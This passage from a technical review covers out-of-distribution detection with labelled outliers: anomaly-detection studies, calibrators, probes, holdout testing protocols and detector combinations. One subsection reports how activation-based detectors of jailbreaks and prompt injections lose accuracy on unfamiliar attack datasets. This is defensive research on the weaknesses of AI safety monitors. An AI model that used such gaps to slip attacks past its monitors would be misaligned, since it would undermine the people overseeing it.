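Domain classifiers may still work on most real inputs, because these are not spread evenly across the input space. People send a summariser web pages, emails and transcripts, so a broad sample of such material may cover most of what it receives, even though the sample covers almost none of the space. The summarisation results support this, since the classifier that Ren and colleagues trained with general web documents detected all three kinds of far shift almost perfectly.

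The Gaussian example can show what breadth contributes. Suppose half of the labelled OOD examples still come from N(4e₁, I) and the other half come from N(0, 4I), which has the same mean as the ID data but twice the standard deviation in every direction. Compared with the broad half alone, the log-odds for ID are

$$100\log 2-\tfrac38\lVert x\rVert^2 ,$$

which become negative at a squared distance of about 185. With both halves together, the ideal classifier gives log-odds of about −5 to the input at x₁ = −10 and −117 to the one at x₂ = 20, so it now flags both. It can still detect the original shift with false-alarm and miss rates of 2.3%.

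This works only if the model can represent a boundary that encloses the ID data. A logistic regression on the 100 numbers can't, because its boundary is always flat. The broad examples lie equally on all sides, so no direction separates them from the ID data better than any other, and the input at x₂ = 20 still gets the same score as an average ID input. A linear detector such as the one Ren and colleagues used can benefit from a broad background only if the ID data lie towards one side of it, as BBC articles apparently do among web documents in that embedding space.

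The labelled examples also have to cover the regions where OOD inputs will appear. The broad examples in the calculation have an average squared distance of 400, and fewer than one in 100,000 has a squared distance below 199. There would be almost no training examples near the input at x₁ = −10, so a real classifier might put its boundary on either side of that input. The classifier can also learn a shortcut. If every background document has the same formatting and no BBC article does, it can rely on the formatting however many subjects the documents cover.

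Finally, an OOD input has to resemble the background more than it resembles the ID data. The legal texts in the translation experiment probably didn't meet this condition, because they shared much of their vocabulary with the ID data.

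## What experiments show on kinds of shift left out of training

Labelled OOD examples can make a detector miss unfamiliar inputs that it would have flagged without the labels. Researchers who left whole kinds of shift out of training have seen this happen, but they have also seen labels from one source help with quite different inputs. Much of this work comes from anomaly detection, where the normal data are the ID data and the anomalies are the OOD inputs.

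### One labelled type of anomaly

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained with and without labelled anomalies. Their main pair is Deep SVDD and Deep SAD. Deep SVDD trains a neural network φ to place normal data close to a fixed point c, and its OOD score is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖². It is a distance detector that learns its own embedding. Deep SAD also pushes labelled anomalies x′ away from c. Apart from constants, its loss is

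$$\sum_i\lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\eta\sum_j\frac{1}{\lVert\phi(x'_j)-c\rVert^2},$$

where η is the weight of the labelled anomalies. Deep SAD still uses a distance as its score, but its use of labelled OOD examples makes it a domain classifier.

In each experiment, one class served as the normal data and another as the labelled anomalies. Ye and colleagues tested every type of anomaly separately, with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal data. One of their datasets contains measurements of a mobile-phone frequency band, taken during normal use or during one of four attacks. The detectors trained on 20,000 normal measurements, and Deep SAD also trained on 2,000 from one attack. The table gives the share of each attack's measurements that the detectors caught (one minus the miss rate).

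| Attack | Deep SVDD, no labels | Deep SAD, first narrowband attack labelled | Deep SAD, unobstructed wideband attack labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, first signal | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband, second signal | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, obstructed | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unobstructed | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Labels for one narrowband attack were enough for Deep SAD to detect the other. But detection of the wideband attacks, which had been almost perfect without labels, fell to 38% and 50%. If all four attacks were equally common, overall detection would still have risen from 51% to 70%, so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed this drop. Labels for a wideband attack caused no such drop, but nearly all narrowband attacks still went undetected.

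The same pattern appeared with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The normal data were 6,000 pictures of tops, and Deep SAD also trained on labelled pictures of shirts, sneakers or both.

| Type of item | No labels | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
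| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

With shirts as the labelled anomalies, Deep SAD detected most pullovers and coats, which look much like shirts, but missed most of the boots that Deep SVDD had detected. Average detection over the eight types without labels rose only from 38% to 40%. With sneakers as the labelled anomalies, detection fell by no more than about one percentage point for any type, and the average over the other eight rose from 32% to 45%. The gain came from sandals, boots and bags, plus two points on shirts. Deep SAD still missed almost 90% of shirts, pullovers and coats.

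Ye and colleagues suggest that labelled anomalies change the scores more when they resemble the normal data. Deep SAD's loss is consistent with this. A labelled anomaly at distance d from c adds 1/d² to the loss, and the slope of that term is −2/d³, so an anomaly ten times as far away is pushed a thousandth as strongly. Deep SVDD already placed many sneakers far from c, so training with sneaker labels could leave most of the embedding unchanged. Separating shirts from tops requires larger changes, and nothing in the loss keeps boots far from c during those changes. Using a distance score does little to keep boots from moving closer to c, because the labels change the space in which the detector measures distance.

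It is hard to predict which types will be detected less well. Ye and colleagues measured similarity by the distance between images. Dresses and bags were equally far from shirts, but labels for shirts made dresses easier to detect and bags harder. In a satellite dataset with very damp grey soil as the normal class, labels for damp grey soil raised the detection of red soil from 67% to 92% but lowered the detection of soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%. The soil with stubble was only slightly further from damp grey soil than red soil was.

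The effect of labels also depends on the type of detector. Training with shirt labels reduced the detection rate of autoencoders, which flag images that they reconstruct badly, from 98% to 90% for boots and from 59% to 7% for trousers. Labels far from the normal data can also reduce detection. The hypersphere classifier, a relative of Deep SAD, detected only 11% of trousers when trained with sneaker labels, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD.

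### More varied labels

Labelling two types of clothing worked much better than labelling one. When the labelled examples were half shirts and half sneakers, average detection over the seven remaining types rose from 35% to 66%, and detection of boots no longer fell. Detection of trousers, which do not closely resemble either labelled type, still fell from 32% to 5%. Adding a second type therefore improved detection of types similar to it, but did not help with a type unlike both.

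In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues compared a broad and a narrow set of labelled examples on handwritten digits in seven colours. The normal data were all red digits, plus the digit 1 in any colour, so a blue 4 was an anomaly but a blue 1 was not. A binary classifier reached an AUROC of 0.98 when its labelled OOD examples were handwritten letters in all seven colours, and 0.75 when they were real anomalies that were all blue.

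Even 0.75 overstates performance on unseen shift, because the test also contained blue anomalies. If the six colours other than red were equally common among the anomalies, and the classifier ranked the blue ones perfectly, its AUROC on the other five colours would be (0.75 − 1/6)/(5/6), or 0.70.

Liznerski and colleagues also trained an image generator to change an anomaly just enough for the classifier to label it normal. For the classifier trained with letters, the generator correctly turned anomalies red or changed them into ones. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, the results were roughly sensible only when the anomaly was blue. A cyan five or a yellow eight did not end up looking like normal data, which suggests that the classifier had learned a rule specific to blue digits.

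The experiment changed the shapes of the labelled examples as well as their colours. But letters resemble the true anomalies less than blue digits do, so shape is unlikely to explain why the letters worked better. Their wider range of colours is a more plausible reason. The experiment used only one choice of normal data, though, and real OOD inputs seldom vary along a single dimension that is as easy to cover as colour.

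A broad set of labelled OOD examples can help even when none of them look like the anomalies. In another test, Liznerski and colleagues used some kinds of German traffic sign as normal data and the remaining kinds as anomalies. The labelled OOD examples came from CIFAR-100, which has no class for traffic signs. Averaged over ten choices of normal signs, the binary classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 and Deep SVDD had 0.58. Simple resemblance between the labelled examples and the anomalies can't explain this gain. Perhaps the network had to learn the shapes and symbols of the normal signs to separate them from so many other images, and those features also distinguished the normal signs from other signs. Deep SVDD was a weak baseline, however, so a better distance detector might have narrowed the gap considerably.

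A recent test on photographs of apple leaves gave an even better result. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to sort 15,675 images into four disease classes and a healthy class, with part held out for testing. The labelled OOD examples were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside the thousand standard ImageNet classes. The OOD test sets, of cars, textures and flowers, contributed no training images. The table gives the AUROC for each.

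| Method | Labelled OOD examples? | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's confidence | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy-based training | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for OOD inputs | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The network with the extra class separated the sets almost perfectly, although it had trained on only 1,600 OOD images. Shah treats this result as an approximate upper bound because the method assumes labelled OOD data from the start, but Outlier Exposure and energy-based training used the same OOD images. The main differences were the loss and the training schedule. The network with the extra class started from general ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier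 at a lower learning rate. Better OOD data therefore can't explain the gap between 0.826 and 0.999 on flowers, and the gap doesn't show that an extra class is generally better.

The size of the gain over a detector without labels is also uncertain. Shah gives two AUROCs for the ordinary classifier on flowers, 0.415 in one place and 0.58 in another. A nearest-neighbour distance computed from the same classifier's embeddings, which is the more relevant comparison for a domain classifier, reached 0.81. The extra class still did much better than that.

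This unseen shift was fairly easy to detect, however. ImageNet-O, cars, textures and flowers are all general image collections, whereas the ID images all show apple leaves photographed in a similar way. A detector could learn to recognise apple-leaf photographs and reject everything else. Shah calls the flowers near shift, but a leaf from another crop or an apple disease outside the five classes would be much nearer. The original collection contained rarer diseases and leaves with several diseases at once, but the study removed these images rather than using them as OOD tests. The result is good evidence that varied photographs can teach a detector to reject other unrelated photographs, but it does not show how the detector would handle an unfamiliar leaf disease.

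### Unseen anomalies at different distances

Ye and colleagues compared their method with a detector that used no labels. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, instead compared many ways of using the labels. Their benchmark, WSADBench, covers 36 methods and 61 datasets. Its tests on unseen anomalies use six further image collections, including woven fabric, metal nuts and medical images, and represent each image as a list of features. Yao and colleagues measured how far each type of anomaly lay from the centre of the normal data, labelled some types for training and kept others for the test. They then raised the share of unseen types among the test anomalies step by step.

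DevNet, PReNet and FEAWAD are methods designed for cases with few labelled anomalies. CatBoost is a general classifier built from decision trees. GANomaly learns to reconstruct normal data and flags inputs that it reconstructs badly. TabPFN and LimiX are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many tables. They take the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to classify, and predict the missing labels without further training.

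When the labelled anomalies were far from the normal data and the unseen ones were near it, DevNet, PReNet and FEAWAD did best when the test contained only familiar types. Their performance dropped sharply as the share of unseen types rose, and at moderate shares they did worse than the tree-based classifiers and tabular foundation models. When the labelled anomalies were near the normal data, these specialised methods did worse than the tabular foundation models even before unseen types were added to the test, whether those types were near or far.

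Some of the drop in the first case would affect any detector, because anomalies near the normal data are harder to find. The change in ranking is more informative, since all the methods faced the same test. On the metal nuts, with half of the test anomalies from unseen types, DevNet gave high scores to the familiar types and scores near zero to the unseen ones. It had learned narrow regions around the labelled anomalies and treated nearly everything outside them as normal. LimiX drew a compact boundary that left both familiar and unseen anomalies on the OOD side. This example comes from a small test set of 22 normal nuts and 93 defective ones.

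GANomaly, by contrast, performed better as the share of unseen types rose when the labelled anomalies were near the normal data and the unseen ones were far from it. This was because the test then contained more far anomalies, which a reconstruction method can find. GANomaly was fairly stable in the other cases too, but usually no better than methods that use no labels. On the metal nuts, it gave low scores to every kind of anomaly and raised many false alarms. A detector can therefore perform poorly even if it is insensitive to the choice of labelled examples.

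These results agree with those of Ye and colleagues more than they may appear to. In the earlier experiments, labels for distant anomalies did little harm but gave little help in detecting anomalies close to the normal data. WSADBench shows that this limitation matters in practice, at least for methods that concentrate on the labelled types.

Yao and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes tabular foundation models more tolerant of new anomalies, but they did not isolate its effect. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine such models on three datasets with changes in geography, social conditions or the frequency of labels, and accuracy fell under every type of shift. Models pretrained on real tables scored higher than models pretrained on synthetic ones, but accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the advantage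 seems to come from a better fit to the ID data. The study tested predictors, not detectors, and a tabular model may well be better at one job than the other. Still, the results give developers some reason to test pretrained detectors on unseen anomalies.

### Learning when the predictor is wrong

An OOD example can carry a correctness label, which records whether the predictor got it right, instead of a domain label. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, used correctness labels to decide when a question-answering system should abstain. The predictor was a language model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy was 81% on held-out SQuAD questions and ranged from 18% to 48% on five other question sets.

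Kamath and colleagues trained a *calibrator*, a separate model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. It was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the predictor's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one other dataset, which represented the OOD data that a developer already knows about. They then tested it on a mix of SQuAD and a third dataset that neither the predictor nor the calibrator had seen. They repeated this for all 20 ordered pairs of known and unknown datasets.

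The main measure was *coverage*, the share of questions that the system can answer while keeping its accuracy on them at a chosen level.

| How the system decides when to abstain | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
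| Domain classifier trained on the same data | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training a calibrator on both SQuAD and known OOD questions raised coverage at 80% accuracy by 2.4 points over training it on SQuAD alone. In a test of 8,000 questions, that amounts to about 190 more answers. The total number of training questions was the same in both cases, so the gain came from their variety. It is much smaller than the 5.4 points gained from training a calibrator at all, but it shows that examples of one shift can help with another.

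The domain classifier used the same type of model, the same seven inputs and training data that also came from SQuAD and one other set. Only its labels differed, and it did worse than the predictor's own probability. Even perfect domain detection would not have been enough. Suppose a system always recognised SQuAD questions, which made up half the test, but had no information about which answers were right. It could answer all the SQuAD questions at 81% accuracy, but only about 2% of the others, at an average accuracy of 39%, before its overall accuracy fell below 80%. Its coverage would be about 51%, lower than either calibrator's. The experiment is therefore evidence for training on OOD data, but not for using domain labels. Correctness labels are harder to obtain, because someone has to know the right answers to the OOD questions.

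The choice of known OOD data also affected these results. The calibrator improved on the predictor's probability for every pair of question sets, and the improvement was largest when the known and unknown sets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA both take their passages from web snippets, and using either as the known set helped with the other. No other set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages.

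The calibrator may have helped so widely partly because it corrected the predictor's overconfidence, which was common to all the new question sets. When the predictor's highest probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time elsewhere. A calibrator trained on one unfamiliar set can learn to trust a given probability less when other features, such as passage length, suggest the question is not from SQuAD. Without the probabilities as input, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56% to 25%.

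More recent work on large language models has been less encouraging. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes, small models that estimate the quality of an answer, mostly from the language model's internal activations. They scored each probe by how well it ranked good answers above bad ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. For short answers from the model Llama 3.1 8B, a simple probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Its score fell to 0.46 when it was trained on a range of other datasets, and to between 0.26 and 0.35 under larger shifts.

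The probability that the language model assigned to its own answer, a baseline that needs no training, scored 0.57. In the short-answer tests, only one method beat this baseline on an unfamiliar dataset. That method combined a probe with the baseline and scored 0.59 on the mildest shift, but 0.25 or less on the larger ones. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) similarly reports that probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems, but not reliably from logic problems to mathematics.

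Kamath and colleagues' calibrator may have transferred better partly because its seven inputs mean much the same thing in every question set, whereas a probe has to learn its signal from thousands of activations. Stacey and colleagues found that probes trained separately on each dataset could work even where a probe from another dataset failed. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but the relation between activations and correctness had changed.

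### Attack prompts from unfamiliar datasets

Classifiers on activations have the same difficulty detecting malicious prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets into a collection of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts ask for harmful material directly. Others are jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in emails and other material the model reads. The benign prompts serve as ID data and the malicious ones as labelled OOD examples. For eleven of the datasets, the source alone determines a prompt's label, because five are entirely benign and six are entirely malicious.

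The detector was a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and test data, its AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The AUROC over all these predictions was 0.912. With three other language models, the AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

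Some of this drop may be an artefact. The second figure pools the scores of 17 separately trained detectors (two closely related datasets are counted as one), and a score of 0.7 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Accuracy on single datasets doesn't have this problem. The table covers the six datasets that have their own official test sets.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
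|---|---|---|
| Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron, benign business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard, mixed prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire, mixed prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav, mixed prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset, mixed prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The detector raised false alarms on 0.8% of the Enron emails when similar emails were in its training data, and on 17.4% when they were not. A new source of harmless inputs can therefore cause as much trouble as a new kind of attack.

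The detector could miss attacks even when they belonged to a familiar category. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the detector caught 91% of AdvBench and only 43% of HarmBench. It caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while a detector on the activations of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none of them. Whether labels carry over to a new dataset therefore depends on the representation as well as the examples, and a person's judgement of which attacks are alike does not predict it well.

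The labels still helped on left-out datasets, where the logistic regression averaged 81.8% accuracy, 5.8 points higher than a simpler baseline that used Mahalanobis distance. The baseline fell furthest behind on injections hidden in other material. The detector's AUROC of 0.912 was also far above chance, so it had clearly learned something about attacks in general, though much less than cross-validation suggested.

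Dataset shortcuts could explain the gap, since a second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. But single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also large, at 12.5 points of accuracy, on datasets containing both classes. Fomin also tested a version of the detector that used a more interpretable form of the activations, and found 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets. Removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated.

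None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap. One removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised detection by 21 points on one left-out set of email injections but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent, and average accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identified a dataset evidently also indicated whether a prompt was an attack.

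## Testing a detector on unfamiliar inputs and reducing its failures

A random split of the OOD data puts the same kinds of input into the training and test sets. That is why the detector of attack prompts looked nearly perfect in ordinary cross-validation but did much worse on left-out datasets. To measure how a detector performs on unfamiliar inputs, a developer has to hold out whole kinds of OOD data. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed an early procedure of this sort in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, because the outliers in training may differ from those in use. The procedure uses three datasets: ID data, outliers for developing the detector, and different outliers for testing it.

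### Holding out whole kinds of data

The developer first sorts the OOD data into kinds, by source as well as by content. Transcripts from two chat services should probably count as one kind, because training on one gives the detector examples similar to the other. The developer then trains the detector several times, leaving out a different kind each time, and tests each version on the kind left out. Repeated training takes almost no compute for a logistic regression on frozen embeddings. For a large network, it may take so much that the developer has to use a few broad groups.

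One way to form such groups is by distance from the ID data. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) does this for time series such as heart recordings and motion-sensor readings. It uses 158 datasets from two public archives, UCR (single-channel series) and UEA (multichannel series). Each dataset in turn serves as the ID data, and the others serve as OOD data. Another dataset of the same type, such as a second set of heart recordings, counts as near shift, and datasets of other types count as far shift.

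The labelled OOD examples came only from far-shift datasets when the test used near shift, and only from near-shift datasets when it used far shift. This kept test sources out of the labelled examples, because a detector trained on a source might simply recognise that source in the test.

In this protocol, the far group was much larger than the near group, so detectors tested on near shift had more varied labelled examples. A developer copying the protocol could use samples of equal size to separate the effect of distance from the effect of quantity. The datasets also differed in length and number of channels, so Lunardi and colleagues resampled each OOD series to the length of the ID series and dropped or copied channels to match. A detector could use the copied channels as a shortcut, because real ID channels are hardly ever identical.

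The table gives the share of OOD series that each detector missed when it accepted 95% of ID series. Every detector used the Mahalanobis distance in a network's embedding space, after scaling each embedding to length 1.

| Training | UCR, far labels, near test | UCR, near labels, far test | UEA, far labels, near test | UEA, near labels, far test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID classes only, no OOD labels | 12.9% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
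| ID against labelled OOD series | 13.3% | 3.1% | 13.3% | 7.4% |
| ID classes, plus a loss that separates labelled OOD series | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| The same, with mixed ID and OOD series (MixOE) | 12.5% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

The additional loss slightly reduced misses in three tests but raised them from 3.3% to 4.2% in the fourth, where the labelled examples were few and all near the ID data. In all four tests, a network trained only to separate ID from OOD series did worse than one trained without OOD labels, though their training also differed in other ways. Outlier Exposure, scored by class confidence, had miss rates of 69% to 76%, so its good results on images evidently did not extend to these series.

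### One result for each kind

A developer should report the miss rate for each kind of unfamiliar input, alongside the miss rate of a distance detector with the same false-alarm rate. The counts below are invented. Both detectors screen inputs to a summariser of BBC articles, and neither was trained on any of the four kinds.

| Kind of OOD input | Inputs | Missed by domain classifier | Missed by distance detector |
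|---|---|---|---|
| Chat transcripts | 400 | 0 | 4 |
| CNN articles | 300 | 6 | 180 |
| Forum posts | 250 | 4 | 10 |
| Computer code | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| All inputs | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 195 (19.5%) |

The domain classifier has a clearly lower total miss rate, at 6%, but it accepts every page of code. This is hard to see in the total because code makes up only a twentieth of the test. Averaging the four miss rates equally gives 26% for the classifier and 17% for the distance detector, so the ranking depends on how the developer averages. If code is common in use, the 6% greatly understates how much the classifier will miss.

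Lunardi and colleagues' results include a milder case of this. The rise from 3.3% to 4.2% on far shift in UEA was uneven across data types. Misses on human-activity data fell from 5.6% to 4.5%, and four other groups changed by less than 0.3 points, but misses on the remaining types taken together rose from 1.3% to 5.6%.

The test set needs enough inputs of each kind to estimate the detector's miss rate on that kind reliably. A detector that misses none of 50 inputs could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%, because a detector with that rate would miss none of 50 inputs about one time in twenty.

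### Thresholds, settings and repeated tests

The developer should set the threshold on ID data used for neither training nor testing. Published studies often set it on the ID test data, which does little harm when comparing methods on a large test set but isn't possible for a system already in use. A threshold set on held-out data has some sampling error. If it is set on 1,000 ID inputs to flag 5% of them, its true false-alarm rate will usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

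Other settings, such as the weight of a loss term, need separate validation data too. Zhang and colleagues added ID and OOD validation samples to their benchmark because earlier studies had tuned detectors on the test samples, which inflates the results. For the CIFAR tests, their OOD validation images come from 20 held-out classes of TinyImageNet, which also supplies one of the test sets. To measure performance on unseen shift, a developer should tune on a source that isn't used in the test.

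Real datasets cover only the kinds of input that somebody thought to collect. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) adds a stress test in which a generative model produces plausible outliers and a random search looks for those that the detector accepts most confidently. This search can find kinds of outliers that the detector misses, but it doesn't estimate how often the system will encounter them.

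In the development process that Hodge and colleagues describe, independent testers check a model before deployment, and if it fails, the team goes back to collect more data or revise the requirements. Once a developer has changed the detector because it missed computer code, code no longer counts as an unseen kind of input, so it helps to hold back at least one other kind until the last test. After that test, the developer can train a final detector on every available kind of OOD data. The earlier test results show how well the training method handles a new kind of input, and they are the best available guide to how the final detector will do.

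### Broader labelled data

If the test reveals a kind of OOD input that the detector misses, the obvious remedy is to add examples of it, and of other kinds, to the training data. This takes little work when the examples already exist. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) supports this approach with an upper bound on a detector's error. One term in the bound covers the difference between the labelled OOD examples and the OOD inputs met in use. It is the largest disagreement between an ideal detector for real inputs and any detector that is ideal on the training distribution.

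If a detector is trained on BBC articles and chat transcripts, adding a few hundred pages of computer code to its training data would settle whether it accepts code, while adding another million transcripts would not. More varied training data can therefore reduce failures on unfamiliar inputs even when more data of the same kind can't.

The experiments described earlier partly support this. Labelling sneakers as well as shirts restored the detection of boots, but not of trousers. In the time-series tests on UEA, the few near-shift examples had harmed far-shift detection, but mixing them with ID series more than reversed the harm. Broader data are therefore worth having, and the same held-out test should be repeated after each addition.

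### A distance detector alongside

A domain classifier and a distance detector tend to miss different inputs, so a system can run both and flag an input if either one does. This adds little computation when both use an embedding that the predictor already computes. The main drawback is that the two detectors must share the false-alarm rate the developer allows.

In the Gaussian example with 100 numbers, the false-alarm allowance was 2.3%. If each detector gets half of it, 1.15%, the classifier's threshold on x₁ rises from 2 to about 2.27, and the threshold on the squared distance rises from about 130 to 135. The total false-alarm rate cannot exceed 2.3%, and it is slightly lower because both detectors flag some of the same ID inputs.

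The combined detector misses an input of the labelled kind only if both detectors miss it, so its miss rate on that kind is at most the classifier's. For these inputs, x₁ has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier misses the 4.2% that fall more than 1.73 standard deviations below the mean. The two far inputs have squared distances of 199 and 498, well above 135.

| Rule | Misses, labelled kind | Input at x₁ = −10 | Input at x₂ = 20 | Misses, OOD data centred at x₁ = −4 |
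|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier alone | 2.3% | Accepted | Accepted | Nearly all |
| Distance detector alone | 81% | Flagged | Flagged | 81% |
| Either, at 1.15% each | At most 4.2% | Flagged | Flagged | 88% |

Combining the detectors protects against far shift much better than against unseen near shift. The combined system misses about two more of every hundred inputs of the labelled kind, but it catches inputs that the classifier would accept with near certainty. It does poorly on OOD data on the opposite side of the ID mean (last column). These data are no further from the mean than the labelled kind, so the distance detector misses most of them, and the classifier does not help.

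The split doesn't have to be even. If the classifier gets 2% and the distance detector 0.3%, misses on the labelled kind fall to 2.6%, and the distance threshold rises only to about 143, which still catches both far inputs. A split like this probably suits a developer who is mainly worried about very strange inputs.

To set such small false-alarm rates without assuming Gaussian data, one can use conformal p-values, as *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) does when it combines several detectors under a fixed false-alarm limit. Given n held-out ID inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

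$$p(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out ID inputs that score at least as high as }x}{n+1}.$$

A new ID input is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 inputs, so flagging inputs with p ≤ 0.0115 flags at most 1.15% of ID inputs on average. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the rule flags x if no more than ten of them score as high as x or higher. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the rule needs at least 86 held-out inputs to flag anything, or at least 333 if the limit is 0.3%.

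Dividing the false-alarm allowance equally among detectors is called the Bonferroni correction. It leaves part of the allowance unused when the detectors largely agree, since two identical detectors at 1.15% each would have a combined false-alarm rate of only 1.15%. *DSDE* (2024) compared several ways of combining a library of nearest-neighbour detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that Bonferroni accepted more ID images than its own, less cautious correction. With only two detectors that work differently, little of the allowance goes unused.

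Those experiments did not pair a domain classifier with a distance detector, but the radio measurements of Ye and colleagues allow a rough check of such a pairing. If a system had raised an alarm whenever either Deep SVDD or Deep SAD (trained with one narrowband attack labelled) did, it would have caught at least 93% of each of the four attacks, with at most 10% false alarms. However, Deep SVDD had its own embedding. A distance detector fitted to Deep SAD's embedding, which the labelled anomalies had altered, might have missed the same attacks as Deep SAD.

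### A trained score that is a distance

A developer can train one detector whose score is a distance instead of running two detectors. Deep SAD is an example, and *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) presents a more flexible version for text. It addresses a weakness of the usual Mahalanobis detector, which averages a document's token embeddings before measuring distance. Suppose every ID document has two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every OOD document has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no detector can separate the documents after averaging.

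AP-OOD uses attention pooling, a weighted average in which some tokens count for more. For a learned vector w and a document with token embeddings z₁ to z_S, the pooled value is

$$a_w(Z)=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}{\sum_{t=1}^{S}e^{\beta w^\top z_t}}\;w^\top z_s .$$

Tokens that point in the direction of w get the most weight, and β controls how much more they get. The method calculates the same quantity over all tokens of all ID training documents, which gives a reference value m_w. With M learned vectors, the squared distance of the document is

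$$d^2(Z)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(a_{w_j}(Z)-m_{w_j}\bigr)^2 .$$

In the two-token example with a single vector w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of an ID document have wᵀz equal to 2 and −2. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the pooled value is 1.93. The reference value is also 1.93, so the distance is zero. Both tokens of an OOD document have wᵀz = 0, so its pooled value is 0 and d² is 1.93², or about 3.7. If β = 0, all tokens count equally and both documents have a pooled value of 0. d² can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis score when β = 0, the documents are of equal length, and there are as many vectors as embedding dimensions.

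Without labelled OOD examples, training makes d² small on ID documents while a further term keeps the vectors from shrinking to zero. With labelled examples, Hofmann and colleagues treat the distance as a probability,

$$p(\text{ID}\mid Z)=e^{-d^2(Z)},$$

and use the loss of a binary classifier. An ID document then adds −log p = d² to the loss, and a labelled OOD document adds −λ log(1 − e^(−d²)), where λ is a weight. With λ = 1, an OOD document at d² = 0.1 adds 2.35 and one at d² = 3 adds only 0.05, so the training effort goes mostly into OOD documents that are still close. The predictor stays frozen, and the calculation takes much less time than running the predictor's encoder.

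Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on the same BBC summariser design as Ren and colleagues. With the detector set to accept 95% of ID articles, it missed an average of 4.7% of OOD documents when trained without labelled OOD examples and 0.11% when trained with 10,000 documents from C4 labelled as OOD. The whole gain came from near shift, where misses fell from 12.9% to 0.05% on CNN and the Daily Mail and from 5.8% to 0.4% on other news publishers. The detector already missed almost no Reddit stories or chat without the labels. Given the same labels, logistic regression missed 0.97% and Deep SAD 0.67%, so the choice of method mattered less than having the labels.

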